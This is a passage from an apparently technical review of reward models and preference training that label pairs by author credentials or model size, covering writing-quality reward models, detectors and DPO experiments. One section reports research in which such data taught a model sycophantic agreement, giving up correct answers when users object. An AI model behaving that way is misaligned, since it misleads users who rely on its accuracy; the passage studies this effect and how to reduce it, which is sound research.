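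The other term, correlation leakage, can affect the weights even when the groups don't differ in style. Suppose experts average 0.5 higher than novices on quality and the same on style, and the two features have a correlation of 0.5 within each group. The best weights are then 0.67 on quality and −0.33 on style. Style helps because it predicts quality within each group, and a text with higher quality than its style predicts is more likely to be an expert's. The reward model therefore penalises a style that both groups use equally. Leakage also runs from spurious features to causal ones, which is how quality lost its weight in the table above.

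The claim holds only "generically" because the two terms can cancel. Moya and colleagues treat this as a coincidence with probability zero, but it happens systematically in an important case. If judges choose according to the Bradley–Terry model, with a reward that depends only on causal features, and the score gaps are small, then μ is proportional to Σ times the true weights. Solving the equation recovers those weights, with zero on every spurious feature. A reward model trained on good judged labels can therefore give a marker no weight even if it correlates with quality. Nothing makes the terms cancel when the labels follow the author, because the difference in style between experts and novices doesn't come from anyone's judgement of quality.

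### Why more pairs of the same kind don't help

A reward model trained on these pairs would still put weight on style even if developers collected many more of them. Moya and colleagues divide the model's error in use into two parts. The first is estimation error, which comes from having a limited number of pairs. Their bound on it shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of that number, apart from a small effect of regularisation. The second is the difference between the best weights for the training data and the best weights for the data on which developers use the model. More pairs bring the learned weights closer to the best ones for the training data, but those include the weight on style.

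How much harm this does depends on where the model is used. If the quality gap between the two texts stays the same, the objective changes by approximately

(β/2) · θ_s · (μ_s in use − μ_s in training).

The weight a reward model puts on style does no damage if style separates good texts from bad ones as well in use as it did in training. That is unlikely after credential-based training, because developers mostly use a reward model to compare outputs from a single language model, and these may differ much less in style than a teacher's reply differs from a novice's.

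In the two-feature example, the average score gap between expert and novice is 4.25, of which style contributes 4 and quality only 0.25. If two outputs have the same style and one is better by 0.5, the experts' average lead in quality, the gap is only 0.25. The probability that the reward model assigns to the better output then falls from 99% to 56%. Training on ten times as many expert–novice pairs would not change these figures.

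Moya and colleagues found the same pattern in a small neural network trained on artificial data. When they reversed the relationship between spurious features and quality, the network picked the better option only about 25% of the time, and further training pairs of the same kind didn't raise that figure. They also trained a language model to choose between hotels whose value depended on features such as price, distance and rating. Building age and lobby size went along with value in training but didn't affect it. The model chose correctly in 92% of cases like those in training, 74% when the spurious features no longer went along with value, and 64% when the relationship was reversed. (They improved the last two figures by adding ties, pairs of equal value with random labels.)

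The labels in the hotel experiment came from a known formula for value, so they are more like carefully judged labels than credential-based ones. If a model relies on spurious features even with those labels, labels based on the author are unlikely to work better.

### Limits of the theory

The equations depend on assumptions that credential-based data can easily violate. Moya and colleagues' straight-line approximation is off by less than 0.02 when the score gap is below 1, and by up to 0.12 when it is 2. An average gap of 4.25 is far outside that range. For normal distributions, the approximation still gets the direction of the weights right, but for other distributions it may get the direction wrong too. Real language models also change their internal features during training, whereas a log-linear policy only reweights fixed ones.

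Moya and colleagues also assume that people's preferences stay the same when a spurious feature changes and the causal ones don't. The assumption makes sense when a person judges the replies, but it can't separate the two kinds of feature when the label comes from the author. If someone rewrites a teacher's reply in a novice's style, the teacher is still its author, so the label stays the same. The label also stays the same if someone makes the reply worse, so by that standard every feature of the text would be spurious, including its quality. Telling markers from quality takes a reader's judgement, which the labels don't record.

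### Networks don't reach the optimum

All of this describes the best possible reward, which real training may not find. Kim and colleagues, in their work on DPO, say that models often miss the optimum because of limited capacity and imperfect optimisation. Also, if a language model's earlier training has left it with a clearer representation of good teaching than of a teacher's style, it might give quality more weight than the formula does.

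That is possible, but the error could just as well go the other way. Moya and colleagues cite research showing that neural networks tend to learn easier features early in training, and stock phrases are probably among them. Once a reward model has reached 92% accuracy by using style, it can gain little more by learning to judge quality.

An experiment on speech gives some idea of what networks learn when they can succeed by recognising the author. Van den Oord and colleagues trained a network to pick the true continuation of a recording from among decoys. From the network's internal features, a simple classifier could then identify the speaker, out of 251, with 97% accuracy, and the speech sound, out of 41, with 65% accuracy. Accuracy on speech sounds was 57% when the decoys came from other recordings by a mixture of speakers, and 65% when they came from other recordings by the same speaker.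 This is probably because a network can reject many decoys from other speakers by voice alone, without learning much about the sounds.

Decoys from other speakers resemble cross-group pairs, and decoys from the same speaker resemble within-group pairs. This is only an analogy, because the task was to predict sound rather than compare quality. But the network learned to recognise speakers without being explicitly trained to, and it learned more about the sounds when the decoys came from the same speaker and the voice couldn't be used to rule them out.

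### Some expert style is worth having

One can also object that the example unfairly treats style as worthless. Experts may write in a certain way because it works. A teacher's short question, for example, is partly a matter of style, and it leaves the pupil room to think.

The reward 0.5q + 2s looks better if readers value style. Suppose that quality and style are again independent, and that a standard deviation of style is worth half as much to the reader as one of quality. The reward then picks the more valuable text in 73% of within-group pairs instead of 58%. If style is worth as much as quality, it does so in 83%. So the damage depends a lot on how much of the difference between experts and novices is useful to readers, which we can't work out from the algebra.

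The reward model gives style four times as much weight as quality because experts and novices differ four times as much in style as in quality. These weights are right only if readers value style and quality in the same ratio. The model can give far too much weight to a style that experts adopted for good reasons, and it gives no weight to a strength that novices share with experts.

The weights can change with the prompt because pE and pN are probabilities given the prompt. A reward model can therefore learn to prefer clinical terms for nurses and plain words for patients, but only if the doctors in the training pairs adapted their language that way.

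## Reward models trained on professional writers' edits and prose

The closest test of these predictions with human experts comes from creative writing. Chakrabarty and colleagues trained reward models on paragraphs that language models had drafted and professional writers had edited, always treating the edited version as better. Most of their pairs compare human writing with machine writing, but one test set compares award-winning authors with writing students. In a later experiment, they scored paragraphs based only on the author's standing.

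### From an edit to a training example

The edits come from an earlier project by the same team, *Can AI writing be salvaged?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2024). They took paragraphs from published fiction and non-fiction, worked out an instruction each might have answered, and had GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 write to those instructions. Eighteen professional writers then edited the drafts, looking for seven kinds of fault, such as clichés and unnecessary exposition. These labels are probably right most of the time, because experts who ranked the drafts against machine-edited and writer-edited versions tended to put the writers' versions first and the unedited drafts last.

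Chakrabarty and colleagues used 1,000 of the corpus's 1,282 pairs for training. Each pair has two quality scores from 1 to 10, one for the draft and one for the edited paragraph. In one example, the score rises from 3.3 to 7.0.

The pairs became training data in two forms. In the pairwise form, a model reads both paragraphs and picks the better one. Each pair appears twice, once in each order, so a paragraph's position doesn't indicate whether it is the better one. In the scalar form, a model reads one paragraph and predicts its score, and training minimises the squared error. Each form yields 2,000 examples.

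In the pairwise form, the edited paragraph is always the right answer, so the label records only which text the writer edited. In the scalar form, two edited paragraphs can have different scores, so a model can learn something about differences in quality among texts from the same source.

The best model overall used both forms. It started from ModernBERT-Large, a fairly small model that processes text but doesn't generate it. The team also trained seven versions of the much larger Llama 3.1 70B, some with Claude 3.5 Sonnet's explanations of the labels.

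### Which test labels came from readers

Chakrabarty and colleagues tested these models on 4,729 comparisons from five sets. According to the paper's appendix, readers chose the labels in three of them:

- *Art or Artifice* has 12 stories from the New Yorker, each with three versions by language models. Three experts ranked the four stories for each prompt.
- LAMP-test comes from the same corpus as the training pairs. Three professional writers ranked a draft, a machine-edited version and a writer-edited version.
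- LM Arena consists of pairs of model-written answers to creative prompts, and users of a public website voted for one of them.

The other two sets have preference labels even though nobody compared the texts. Synthetic Mirror pairs 280 paragraphs of New Yorker fiction by award-winning authors with versions by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the author's paragraph always gets the preference label. Style Mimic pairs writing by award-winning authors with writing by students, and again the author's text always gets the label.

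A model that could only identify award-winning authors would get every pair in these two sets right. The two sets contain 30% of the comparisons but make up 40% of the weight in the headline accuracy of 74.3%, which is an unweighted average over the five sets. The best model averages 68.1% on the three sets that readers labelled.

The source labels may also be wrong for some readers. In blind comparisons for *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), readers with a Master of Fine Arts (MFA) strongly preferred human passages to passages that models wrote from a prompt, but college-educated general readers rated the models' passages higher for writing quality.

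### The same tests with a detector

Chakrabarty and colleagues also ran Pangram, a commercial detector that estimates whether a language model wrote a text. Pangram was not trained to judge writing quality, so its results show roughly how well a system can judge it just by recognising machine-written text.

| Test set | Label set by | Best writing-quality model | Pangram detector | o1, without special training |
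|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic Mirror | Source | 99.8% | 100% | 25.8% |
| *Art or Artifice* | Readers | 80.6% | 72.6% | 67.4% |
| LAMP-test | Readers | 72.6% | 56.5% | 39.8% |
| Style Mimic | Source | 67.3% | 47.3% | 68.7% |
| LM Arena | Readers | 51.0% | 48.4% | 56.7% |

The 99.8% on Synthetic Mirror is the least informative result in the table, since the detector scored slightly higher. A model could reach 99.8% by judging prose very well or just by detecting which paragraph a machine wrote.

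*Art or Artifice* is also largely inconclusive. One story in four is human-written, so half of the pairs include a human-written story. (The paper reports 25%, which doesn't fit the design.) A detector that got all of those pairs right and guessed on the rest would score 75%, close to Pangram's result. If the writing-quality model also got them all right, its overall score of 80.6% would imply 61% accuracy on pairs of machine-written stories. There are only 36 such pairs, too few to distinguish 61% from chance.

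On LAMP-test, the writing-quality model leads Pangram by 16 percentage points, and this time professional writers chose the labels, which makes the result better evidence that the model learned something about quality. However, the test pairs come from the same corpus as the training pairs, and Pangram is designed to tell human text from machine text, but an edited draft mixes both. A fairer comparison would be with a detector trained to tell these edits from these drafts.

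The purely pairwise ModernBERT model is more or less that detector, and it scored 71.2% on LAMP-test, compared with 76.1% for the purely scalar model. The difference was much larger on *Art or Artifice*, 54.2% against 80.6%, perhaps partly because the pairwise model has to process two long stories at once. The models therefore seem to have learned something from the graded scores that they didn't learn from knowing only which text had been edited.

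Detector scores can change with editing as well as with a text's origin. *Style as a Confound* (2026) compared scores for 135,389 academic documents before and after professional editing. Editing lowered scores on some detectors and raised them on others. Detectors may therefore be responding partly to polish, which could raise or lower their accuracy on tests of quality.

On LM Arena, the best writing-quality model did no better than chance, and no system in the comparison scored above 60%. The site's users may want different things from a story than professional writers do.

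### Award-winning authors against students

Style Mimic is the only set that compares human experts with less credentialed humans. Twenty-eight MFA students each studied 20 samples of an award-winning author's prose and a description of the author's style. They then wrote their own version of one of the author's paragraphs, working from an instruction that described it.

The detector doesn't help here because people wrote both texts. The best writing-quality model still chose the author's paragraph in 67.3% of pairs, so it must have used something other than the difference between human and machine text. That could be quality or some other sign of a well-known author, and labels set by source can't distinguish the two.

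Models can detect the signal, whatever it is, without training on professional edits. OpenAI's o1, which had no such training, scored 68.7%, and GPT-4o scored 67.3% when given five examples. With only 150 distinct pairs, each figure has a sampling error of seven or eight percentage points, so the three results are effectively the same. The large models may also have an unfair advantage, because their training data could include the published originals.

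The Llama versions show more clearly that a model can do well on Synthetic Mirror and poorly on Style Mimic. Four of them scored at least 99% on Synthetic Mirror but between 38.6% and 54.3% on Style Mimic. A fifth scored 88.1% on Synthetic Mirror and 35.6% on Style Mimic, where it preferred the student's imitation in almost two thirds of the pairs.

One possible explanation is the editors' background. The 2024 paper calls them professional writers, but the later one describes them as MFA students. A model that had learned to favour such writers' style would tend to prefer the students to the famous authors, as the theory of source labels predicts. This can't fully explain the result, because Skywork, a general-purpose reward model not trained on these edits, scored just 34.0%. The students' paragraphs may have some quality that reward models often favour.

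### What nine writers preferred

Chakrabarty and colleagues also checked their best model against professional writers, using only text written by language models. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 wrote 100 drafts of fiction, non-fiction and marketing copy. Versions of these models that had learned from the professional edits then produced 20 edited candidates for each draft. The team discarded candidates that scored lower than the draft, then kept the draft, a random remaining candidate and the highest-scoring one.

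Nine writers ranked these sets of three, with three writers per set, giving 300 rankings. The highest-scoring candidate had an average rank of 1.58, against 2.09 for the random one and 2.26 for the draft. Across all pairs, the writers' preferences matched the model's scores 66% of the time.

| Difference between the two scores | Chance that a writer preferred the higher-scoring text |
|---|---|
| 0.5 or less | 55% |
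| More than 1 | 72% |
| More than 3 | 80% |

The model's real accuracy may be higher than 66%, because the writers make mistakes too. If each writer picks the better text 80% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated to the model's, 66% agreement corresponds to a model that is right 77% of the time. By comparison, a reward that depended mostly on style was right in 58% of within-group pairs in the two-feature example, although the numbers in that example are invented.

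A preference for human authors can't explain this result. When a draft is paired with its edited version, a model could still do well by noticing the editing. Comparing the two edited candidates is a better test because the same system produced both, and the writers tended to prefer the higher-scoring one there too. But the team recruited the judges through the mailing lists of MFA programmes, so judges and editors may share tastes that other readers don't have.

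The team also took the paragraphs in LAMP-test, which have eight edits on average, and applied the edits one at a time. The median score rose by about 0.2 with each edit, even though the model had trained only on paragraphs with none of the edits or all of them. The scores may have risen because each edit improved the paragraph a little, or because each edit removed another phrase typical of a language model and the score depended on the number of such phrases. Nobody ranked the partly edited versions, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer either explanation.

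Tuhin Chakrabarty, who co-wrote the reward-model paper, also worked on *Death of the Novel(ty)* (Saakyan, Kim and colleagues, 2025), which compared the model's scores with experts' close readings. In that study, 26 professional writers judged individual expressions in 50 passages from the New Yorker and 50 by the open models OLMo and OLMo-2. A small follow-up covered newer models. In passages with higher writing-quality scores, the writers were more likely to find an expression creative (odds ratio 1.30) and suited to its context (1.33). Pangram's scores predicted neither judgment.

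This result may not cleanly separate quality from authorship, because the same writers were also less likely to find an expression creative if a language model had written it, with odds a little over half those for human text. If the analysis pooled both kinds of passage without adjusting for the source, a model that only recognised human writing would also have predicted creativity. Pangram told the two kinds apart perfectly, so its failure to predict creativity is puzzling, unless that analysis was mainly of differences among the human passages.

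*Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (2025) compared the scores with the number of faults that annotators had marked. Texts with more faults tended to score lower, but the correlation was stronger for news articles (magnitude 0.48) than for texts from MS MARCO, a question-answering dataset (0.19). Outside fiction, the scores seem to reflect faults to some extent, but only weakly in some genres.

### Scores set by an author's standing

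The edited paragraphs all began as machine drafts, so the training data had no high scores for writing that was human from the start. To fix this, Chakrabarty and colleagues added 100 paragraphs by five award-winning authors and 80 that MFA students had published in literary magazines. No one rated these paragraphs individually. The researchers gave every paragraph by the award winners a 10 and every student paragraph a 7.5, which they chose because it is halfway between an average score of 5 and the maximum.

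They then used the retrained model to compare writing by people and language models. With short prompts of about 30 words, the language models' median scores ranged from 4.8 to 6.6, while the award-winning authors' paragraphs had a median of 8.9. With detailed prompts of 150 to 200 words, the best language models reached about 7.0 and the students 8.6. The team concluded that language models were far behind trained writers.

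The scores can't support that conclusion, because the answer was already in the training data. Squared-error training pulls each prediction towards the average label of similar texts. For a text y, the best possible prediction is

score(y) = 10 · P(author | y) + 7.5 · P(student | y) + s(y) · P(edit corpus | y),

where the probabilities describe which part of the training data a text like y would come from, and s(y) is the average score of similar texts in the edit corpus. If y is unmistakably the work of a published human writer, the last term disappears. Its score must then lie between 7.5 and 10, however good or bad it is.

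Suppose the model could recognise these human paragraphs but couldn't tell authors from students at all. It would give every one of them the average of the 180 new labels:

(100 · 10 + 80 · 7.5) / 180 = 8.9.

This is the award-winning authors' median, and the students' 8.6 is close. The match may be a coincidence, but it means a model with no ability to judge human prose could have produced much the same result.

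The experiment shows that the high scores carry over to new texts. The award-winning authors' median score comes from 50 paragraphs, and only five of these authors had appeared in the training data. So the model learned something that award-winning authors have in common, beyond the habits of those five, though this common feature may not be what makes them good.

Comparisons between language models are more reliable, since no model's score was fixed by reputation. The models' scores rose with more detailed prompts, which fits the idea that they write better when they don't have to invent the content. But the detailed prompts summarised the authors' own paragraphs, so some of the improvement may come from borrowed material. Newer models have since replaced all the models compared here, including GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

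### When both texts come from the same kind of author

A test that includes only human text or only machine text can keep models from relying on the difference between the two. Ying, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *Beyond Correctness* with WritingPreferenceBench, a set of 1,800 pairs of machine-written texts in English and Chinese. They removed texts with serious errors and had trained annotators score the rest for creativity, style and emotional effect. They kept a pair only if at least two of three annotators agreed on the better text and the scores differed by at least one point on a scale from 0 to 3.

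Four standard reward models averaged 52.7% on these pairs, barely better than guessing. One of the English results is probably a copying error, because two models have the same score in seven of the eight genres. Leaving one of them out raises the average to 53.5%. A reward model that writes out its reasoning before choosing reached 81.8% in English and 73.3% in Chinese, but two others of the same type scored between 50% and 63%.

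These models were trained on ordinary preference data, not author credentials, so their failure isn't evidence about source labels. It does show how hard the task becomes when the texts don't differ in obvious ways. These texts still differed to some extent in length. Ying and colleagues say they matched them for length, but the chosen English texts average 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840.

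In *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2026) used only human-written stories, from a Reddit forum where people respond to writing prompts. In each pair, the story with more upvotes counts as the better one. To make the votes more reliable, they required every story to have at least 10 votes and the two stories' votes to differ by at least 25%. The winner also had to be the newer story, so that it couldn't win just by having been online longer. Longer stories won 65% of the remaining pairs, so the team removed pairs until length no longer predicted the winner.

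They trained reward models on 43,827 such pairs, and the best matched the votes in 78% of test pairs, compared with 73% for the best language model without this training. Upvotes come from readers, but can also depend on humour, timing or an author's reputation. The result was much weaker outside the forum. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote new stories, and 46 people compared the stories that the reward model scored highest and lowest for each prompt. They preferred the highest-scored story only 56.4% of the time.

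Fein and colleagues also tested their best model on the five sets from Chakrabarty and colleagues. It scored 50.2% on Synthetic Mirror, so it showed no preference for award-winning authors over machines. On Style Mimic it scored 66.8%, about the same as the model trained on professional edits. The Llama versions trained on edits had shown the reverse pattern, scoring almost perfectly on Synthetic Mirror and poorly on Style Mimic. A reward model can evidently learn to tell people from machines without learning to tell famous authors from students, and vice versa.

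### Human stories that reward models rank too low

StoryRMB, the benchmark from Xia and colleagues, mixes human-written and machine-written stories. For each of 1,133 prompts, a model has to pick the best of four stories, so random guessing would score 25%. Of the existing models, GPT-4o scored highest, at 66.3%. The models did worse when the story labelled best was written by a human, which Xia and colleagues interpret as a bias towards machine-written text.

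This interpretation depends on the labels. For prompts with a human story, the team presumed that the human story was the best of the four and asked annotators to confirm this. Of the 600 such prompts, they dropped 91 because the annotators were unsure and kept 509, so there is no sign that the annotators ever chose a machine's story. The human stories may have been better each time, but confirming a suggested answer is also easier than rejecting it. These labels fall between source labels and judged ones. The human writers were users of the same Reddit forum, not professionals.

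Xia and colleagues tested the writing-quality model trained on professional edits, and it scored 24.0%, no better than guessing. This is surprising, because a model that had only learned to recognise human text would have scored about 59% by picking the human story when there was one and guessing otherwise. The model may have learned to recognise polished literary prose, which amateur stories don't resemble, or it may perform poorly on texts longer than the paragraphs it was trained on.

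The reward model that Xia and colleagues first trained on direct contrasts between human and machine-written stories also did badly on this benchmark, scoring under 30%. This was again far below the 59% it would have earned by recognising human authors. If it relied on surface differences, as they suspect, those differences were specific to the training stories and didn't identify human writing in general.

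Their final model used more closely matched pairs and reached 75.0%. In one set of pairs, the rejected text was a human story that a language model had altered to make it worse, changing only the ending or some other limited part. But when the final model chose among several stories, it tended to pick ones with more very short and very long sentences than even the stories the benchmark labels as best. Xia and colleagues think it may treat this irregular rhythm, which is typical of human prose, as a stand-in for quality.

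## Pairs labelled by which model wrote them

Source labels are easier to study when the authors are language models. A researcher can pick any two models, have both answer every prompt, and always mark the same model's answer as chosen. They can then reverse the labels or swap in other models and retrain, which isn't possible with an archive of human experts and novices.

These experiments are only an analogy for human credentials. Most of them train a language model by DPO, which leaves the reward implicit, and the researchers test what the trained model writes rather than how a separate reward model scores texts.

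### A larger model's answers can teach quality

Geng and colleagues tested labels based on model size with Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an 8-billion-parameter model trained to follow instructions but not yet trained on preferences. Its developers had built preference data for it from the answers of much larger models, with GPT-4o as the judge. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts from that data, had two small models answer them, and always marked the larger model's answer as chosen.

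| Preference data | Average on 11 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data, judged by GPT-4o | 63.0 |

The best of the simple datasets did as well as the original one. On the ten benchmarks with answers that a program can check, training on either the 3B-over-1.5B pairs or the original data raised the average from 61.7 to 66.1, so the trained model became better at the tasks themselves. Style could still explain part of the overall gain, because a language model judges the answers on the remaining benchmark, AlpacaEval 2.

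The labels were probably right most of the time. When GPT-4o compared the answers of the 3B and 1.5B models, its choices matched the size rule on 80.5% of pairs. If all those choices were correct, the larger model's average lead would be about 1.2 standard deviations by the bell-curve formula. Training on GPT-4o's labels for the same pairs gave an average of 62.9, so changing about a fifth of the labels brought no improvement.

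In a smaller experiment, Geng and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to prefer its own answers to those of a 3B model from the same family. Its average on eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3. With the labels reversed it fell to 63.2, and when the model simply imitated its own answers it fell to 62.7. These changes are small, but the chosen answers were no better than what the model could already write, so imitation can't explain the improvement. The contrast between the two answers seems to have taught the model something. (The same kind of contrast can also teach a model to add bold headings.)

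### When a wider gap stops helping

Geng and colleagues then paired seven Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5B to 72B, in all 21 combinations. GPT-4o rated each model's answers from 1 to 5. The trained model improved more as the gap between the two models' average ratings widened, but the gains levelled off beyond a gap of about 0.55 points.

Training on two of the 21 datasets made the model worse. In both, the chosen answers came from the 72B model, and the rejected ones came from the 32B or the 14B model. Both the chosen and rejected answers became less probable during training. The DPO loss permits this because it depends only on how the probability of the chosen answer changes relative to that of the rejected one. Geng and colleagues suspect that the model was learning to avoid answers much better than its own. If so, pairing leading experts with slightly less accomplished ones could also do harm,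 even when every label is right.

### Why two weak models can improve a stronger one

Geng and colleagues prove a version of the result for logistic regression to explain how a model can learn from answers worse than its own. Each question is a point with random coordinates, and the right answer, yes or no, depends on which side of a plane the point lies. A model is a direction that defines its own plane, so its accuracy depends only on the angle between its direction and the one that defines the true plane.

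Let c be the direction of the more accurate of the two weak models and r that of the less accurate one, both with length 1. Training makes the stronger model, called the student, favour c's answers over r's. Questions on which c and r agree have no effect. Averaged over all questions, each training step moves the student in proportion to

(c − r)/√(2π).

The component of c − r along the true direction is the cosine of c's angle with that direction minus the cosine of r's. It is positive whenever c is more accurate than r, however inaccurate both are. The rest of c − r comes from differences between the two models' mistakes. In high dimensions, those differences are usually nearly perpendicular to the student's mistakes, so at first they do little harm.

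They do more damage later in training. Suppose the student is right 70% of the time, the two weak models are right 60% and 55% of the time, and all three make unrelated mistakes. The student's accuracy then peaks at about 70.2%. If training continues, the student's direction approaches that of c − r, and its accuracy falls toward 53.5%. Geng and colleagues therefore describe a "sweet spot" in the length of training.

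The vector c − r contains every systematic difference between the two models, including those that don't affect accuracy. The proof treats the differences unrelated to accuracy as random noise, but they may not be random between real language models or between experts and novices.

### Better reasoning or just more right answers

In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined how stronger and weaker models' solutions to mathematics problems differ. A 3B model wrote every rejected solution, and one of six stronger models wrote each chosen one. A judge model rated all the solutions from 1 to 5 on five qualities, including whether each step followed from the one before. On that quality, the average gap between chosen and rejected solutions widened from 0.96 points with the weakest of the six models to 2.08 with the strongest. The gaps on the other four qualities widened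 too.

As the gap grew, the model trained on these pairs improved steadily in science and coding. It hardly improved any further in mathematics, the only subject in the training data, perhaps because it was already good at mathematics.

Stronger models also get more final answers right, so the trained model might have learned only from that difference. Lee and colleagues tested this by pairing solutions from a single model and varying only whether the chosen and rejected solutions reached the right answer. Training on right solutions preferred to wrong ones raised the model's mathematics score from about 71.1% to 73.0%, and training on wrong solutions preferred to other wrong ones raised it to 71.9%. Preferring right solutions to other right ones, or wrong solutions to right ones, gave results between these two scores.

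Lee and colleagues conclude that correctness contributes to the gain but doesn't dominate it. The range of 1.1 points is small, but it is more than half of the largest gain, 1.9 points. The more useful finding for source labels may be that training on reversed labels also helped. A model can score better after preference training even when the labels mark the worse text as preferred, so a higher score alone doesn't prove that the labels identified the better text.

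### Habits transfer as well

The same training can pass on a habit that happens to be more common in the chosen model. Blank and colleagues studied sycophantic agreement, in which a model gives up a correct answer because the user objects. They asked each model 1,000 multiple-choice questions that it could answer correctly, then challenged it in 11 ways, from "Are you sure?" to "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake."

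Their main subject was OLMo 3, an open model whose developers had used the size rule for about half of its preference data. Qwen3-32B wrote every chosen answer in that half, and Qwen3-0.6B wrote every rejected one. The larger model gave in to the user 22.5 times as often as the smaller one. The rate at which OLMo 3 gave in rose to 35% after training on these pairs, and fell to 0.6% after training on them with the labels reversed.

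Almost nothing in the data looks sycophantic. Only 4% of the conversations in the full preference dataset have more than one turn, and a user corrects a fact in 11 examples. A judge model found that 5.9% of chosen answers and 6.4% of rejected ones agreed with a position the user had taken. When only one answer in a pair endorsed a false belief, it was the chosen one just 10.6% of the time. Someone who read the pairs would probably conclude that they discouraged sycophancy.

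To find out whether the habit came from the models that wrote the answers, Blank and colleagues trained on 15 datasets, each with a different pair of models from the same family. They then predicted how often the trained model would give in from

ln(s₁/s₂),

where s₁ and s₂ are the rates at which the chosen and the rejected model gave in. This is a rough stand-in for the log density ratio, and for the two Qwen3 models it equals 3.1. It accounted for 76% of the variation between the trained models (R² = 0.76).

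The relationship is strong, but larger models tended to be more sycophantic in this study, so the ratio may partly reflect size. Several of the challenges also tell the model to correct itself, and larger models may be better at following instructions. If so, the trained model could have learned a useful skill that it applies in the wrong place, and a developer might find it hard to remove the sycophancy without losing the skill.

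### Judged labels and filtering

Pairs labelled by a judge raised sycophancy less. In another part of OLMo 3's data, the answers come from a pool of 23 models and GPT-4.1 is the judge. Training on that part alone raised sycophancy less than half as much as training on the full dataset, while training on the size-labelled pairs alone raised it more than the full dataset did. The judge may not be the only reason for the weaker effect, because so many models wrote the answers that no single model's habits separate the chosen ones from the rejected ones.

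Blank and colleagues saw the same difference with Tülu 3. Training on the developers' original judged preference pairs had slightly lowered the model's sycophancy. Sycophancy more than doubled when the pairs instead came from the two Qwen3 models answering the same prompts, with the larger model's answer always labelled as preferred.

The sycophancy seems to come from pairs throughout the dataset, so a developer probably couldn't remove it by deleting a few bad ones. Blank and colleagues tried a filtering method that compares the change each pair encourages inside the model with the change that training produced. In earlier work on a different fault, removing the 30,000 most suspicious pairs had eliminated 63% of the unwanted behaviour, but here removing 60,000 had little effect. They also used a second method to select the 25,000 pairs most likely to cause sycophancy, and training on those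 raised it hardly more than training on 25,000 random pairs. About 75,000 random pairs were enough to produce the full effect.

The contrast between the two models mattered more than the chosen answers. Training a model only to imitate the chosen answers increased its sycophancy less than half as much as DPO did, while six other methods that use a contrast increased it at least as much as DPO.

Blank and colleagues recommend choosing models with similar levels of sycophancy. The plateau that Geng and colleagues found makes this more practical, because a moderate gap in quality is enough and the two models needn't be as far apart in size as 32B and 0.6B. But a developer can only match authors on habits that someone has measured. Blank and colleagues measured only sycophancy, in trained models of 7B and 8B, and human experts and novices may differ in many habits that nobody has measured.

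### When the rejected text is the model's own

In self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), the model in training writes the rejected texts. *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) starts with prompts that already have good answers. The model writes its own answer to each prompt, and the existing answer is always labelled as preferred. A new version of the model then learns to prefer the existing answers, using the same loss as DPO with the old version as the reference model. The new version writes the rejected answers for the next round.

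Write p_t(y | x) for the model's distribution after round t and p*(y | x) for the distribution of the existing answers. If a round of training reaches its optimum, the next version satisfies

p_{t+1}(y | x) ∝ p_t(y | x) · (p*(y | x)/p_t(y | x))^(1/λ),

where λ plays the role of β in DPO. With λ = 1 the old version cancels out, and the model matches the existing answers after one round. Once the two distributions are the same, the ratio is 1 and further rounds change nothing.

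Training on expert-over-novice pairs has no such stopping point. Suppose again that 20% of novice tutors' replies and 1% of teachers' replies open with "Good try", and that the model opens 1% of its replies that way. SPIN with the teachers' replies as the target would keep the model's rate at 1%. DPO on teacher-over-novice pairs with β = 1 would lower it to 0.04%, so the model would avoid the phrase far more than the teachers do. It would exaggerate any other authorship marker in the same way.

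Chen and colleagues describe the existing answers as human, but the answers came from UltraChat200k, a set of dialogues produced by OpenAI's Turbo models. The experiment therefore compares one model with another. Over four rounds, the trained 7B model's average on six benchmarks rose from 58.14 to 63.16, while training it further to imitate the same answers added less than 1%. After one round it already scored about the same as a model trained by DPO on 62,000 pairs that GPT-4 had judged. This supports the finding that a source label can indicate quality without a judge.

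Each round improved the model less than the one before. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Triplets Better Than Pairs* that when the model's answer is identical to the existing one, the loss is the same whatever the model does, which can make training unstable. They also found that the existing answers could earn higher implicit rewards than the model's own answers and still be less probable. The implicit reward measures how much an answer's probability has changed since the last round, so a very improbable answer can become much more probable and still be improbable. A model trained by DPO may therefore rank expert text above novice text but seldom write like an expert.

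### A reward model that learns to recognise authors

Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, trained a separate reward model called POLAR on authorship itself. POLAR reads a prompt, a reference text and a candidate text. In the first stage of training, one language model writes two texts, A₁ and A₂, and a different one writes B. The loss is

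−log σ(r(x, A₁, A₂) − r(x, A₁, B)),

so a candidate gets a high score if it seems to have the same author as the reference. Nothing in this stage marks either language model as better.

In the second stage, people rank three answers by a single language model, so recognising the author no longer helps. The best answer serves as the reference, and POLAR learns to score the second-best above the worst. To use POLAR, developers give it a good reference answer for each prompt and train a language model on its scores.

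Dou and colleagues compared versions of the 7B reward model by training the same language model with each one.

| Reward model | Language model's average on 20 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 56.5 |
| Human rankings, no reference answer | 59.7 |
| Human rankings, with reference answer | 60.8 |
| Authorship first, then human rankings, with reference answer | 63.2 |

Learning to recognise authors added 2.4 points, so it can be good preparation for learning about quality, possibly because two answers by the same model often share their reasoning and conclusion as well as their wording, which teaches the reward model to compare content. But people's judgements still determined which differences counted as better, and training on credential-based labels alone omits those judgements.

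The version without the authorship stage predicted people's preferences about as well as POLAR did, but it was worse for training a language model. So reward models with similar accuracy on preference pairs can still differ in important ways.

### Rewards from expert demonstrations

Several recent methods train a language model and a reward model against each other. The reward model, called a discriminator, learns to distinguish an expert's texts from the language model's, and the language model learns to write texts that the discriminator classifies as the expert's. Every label records whether the expert or the language model wrote the text, so what the language model learns depends on which differences the discriminator can detect.

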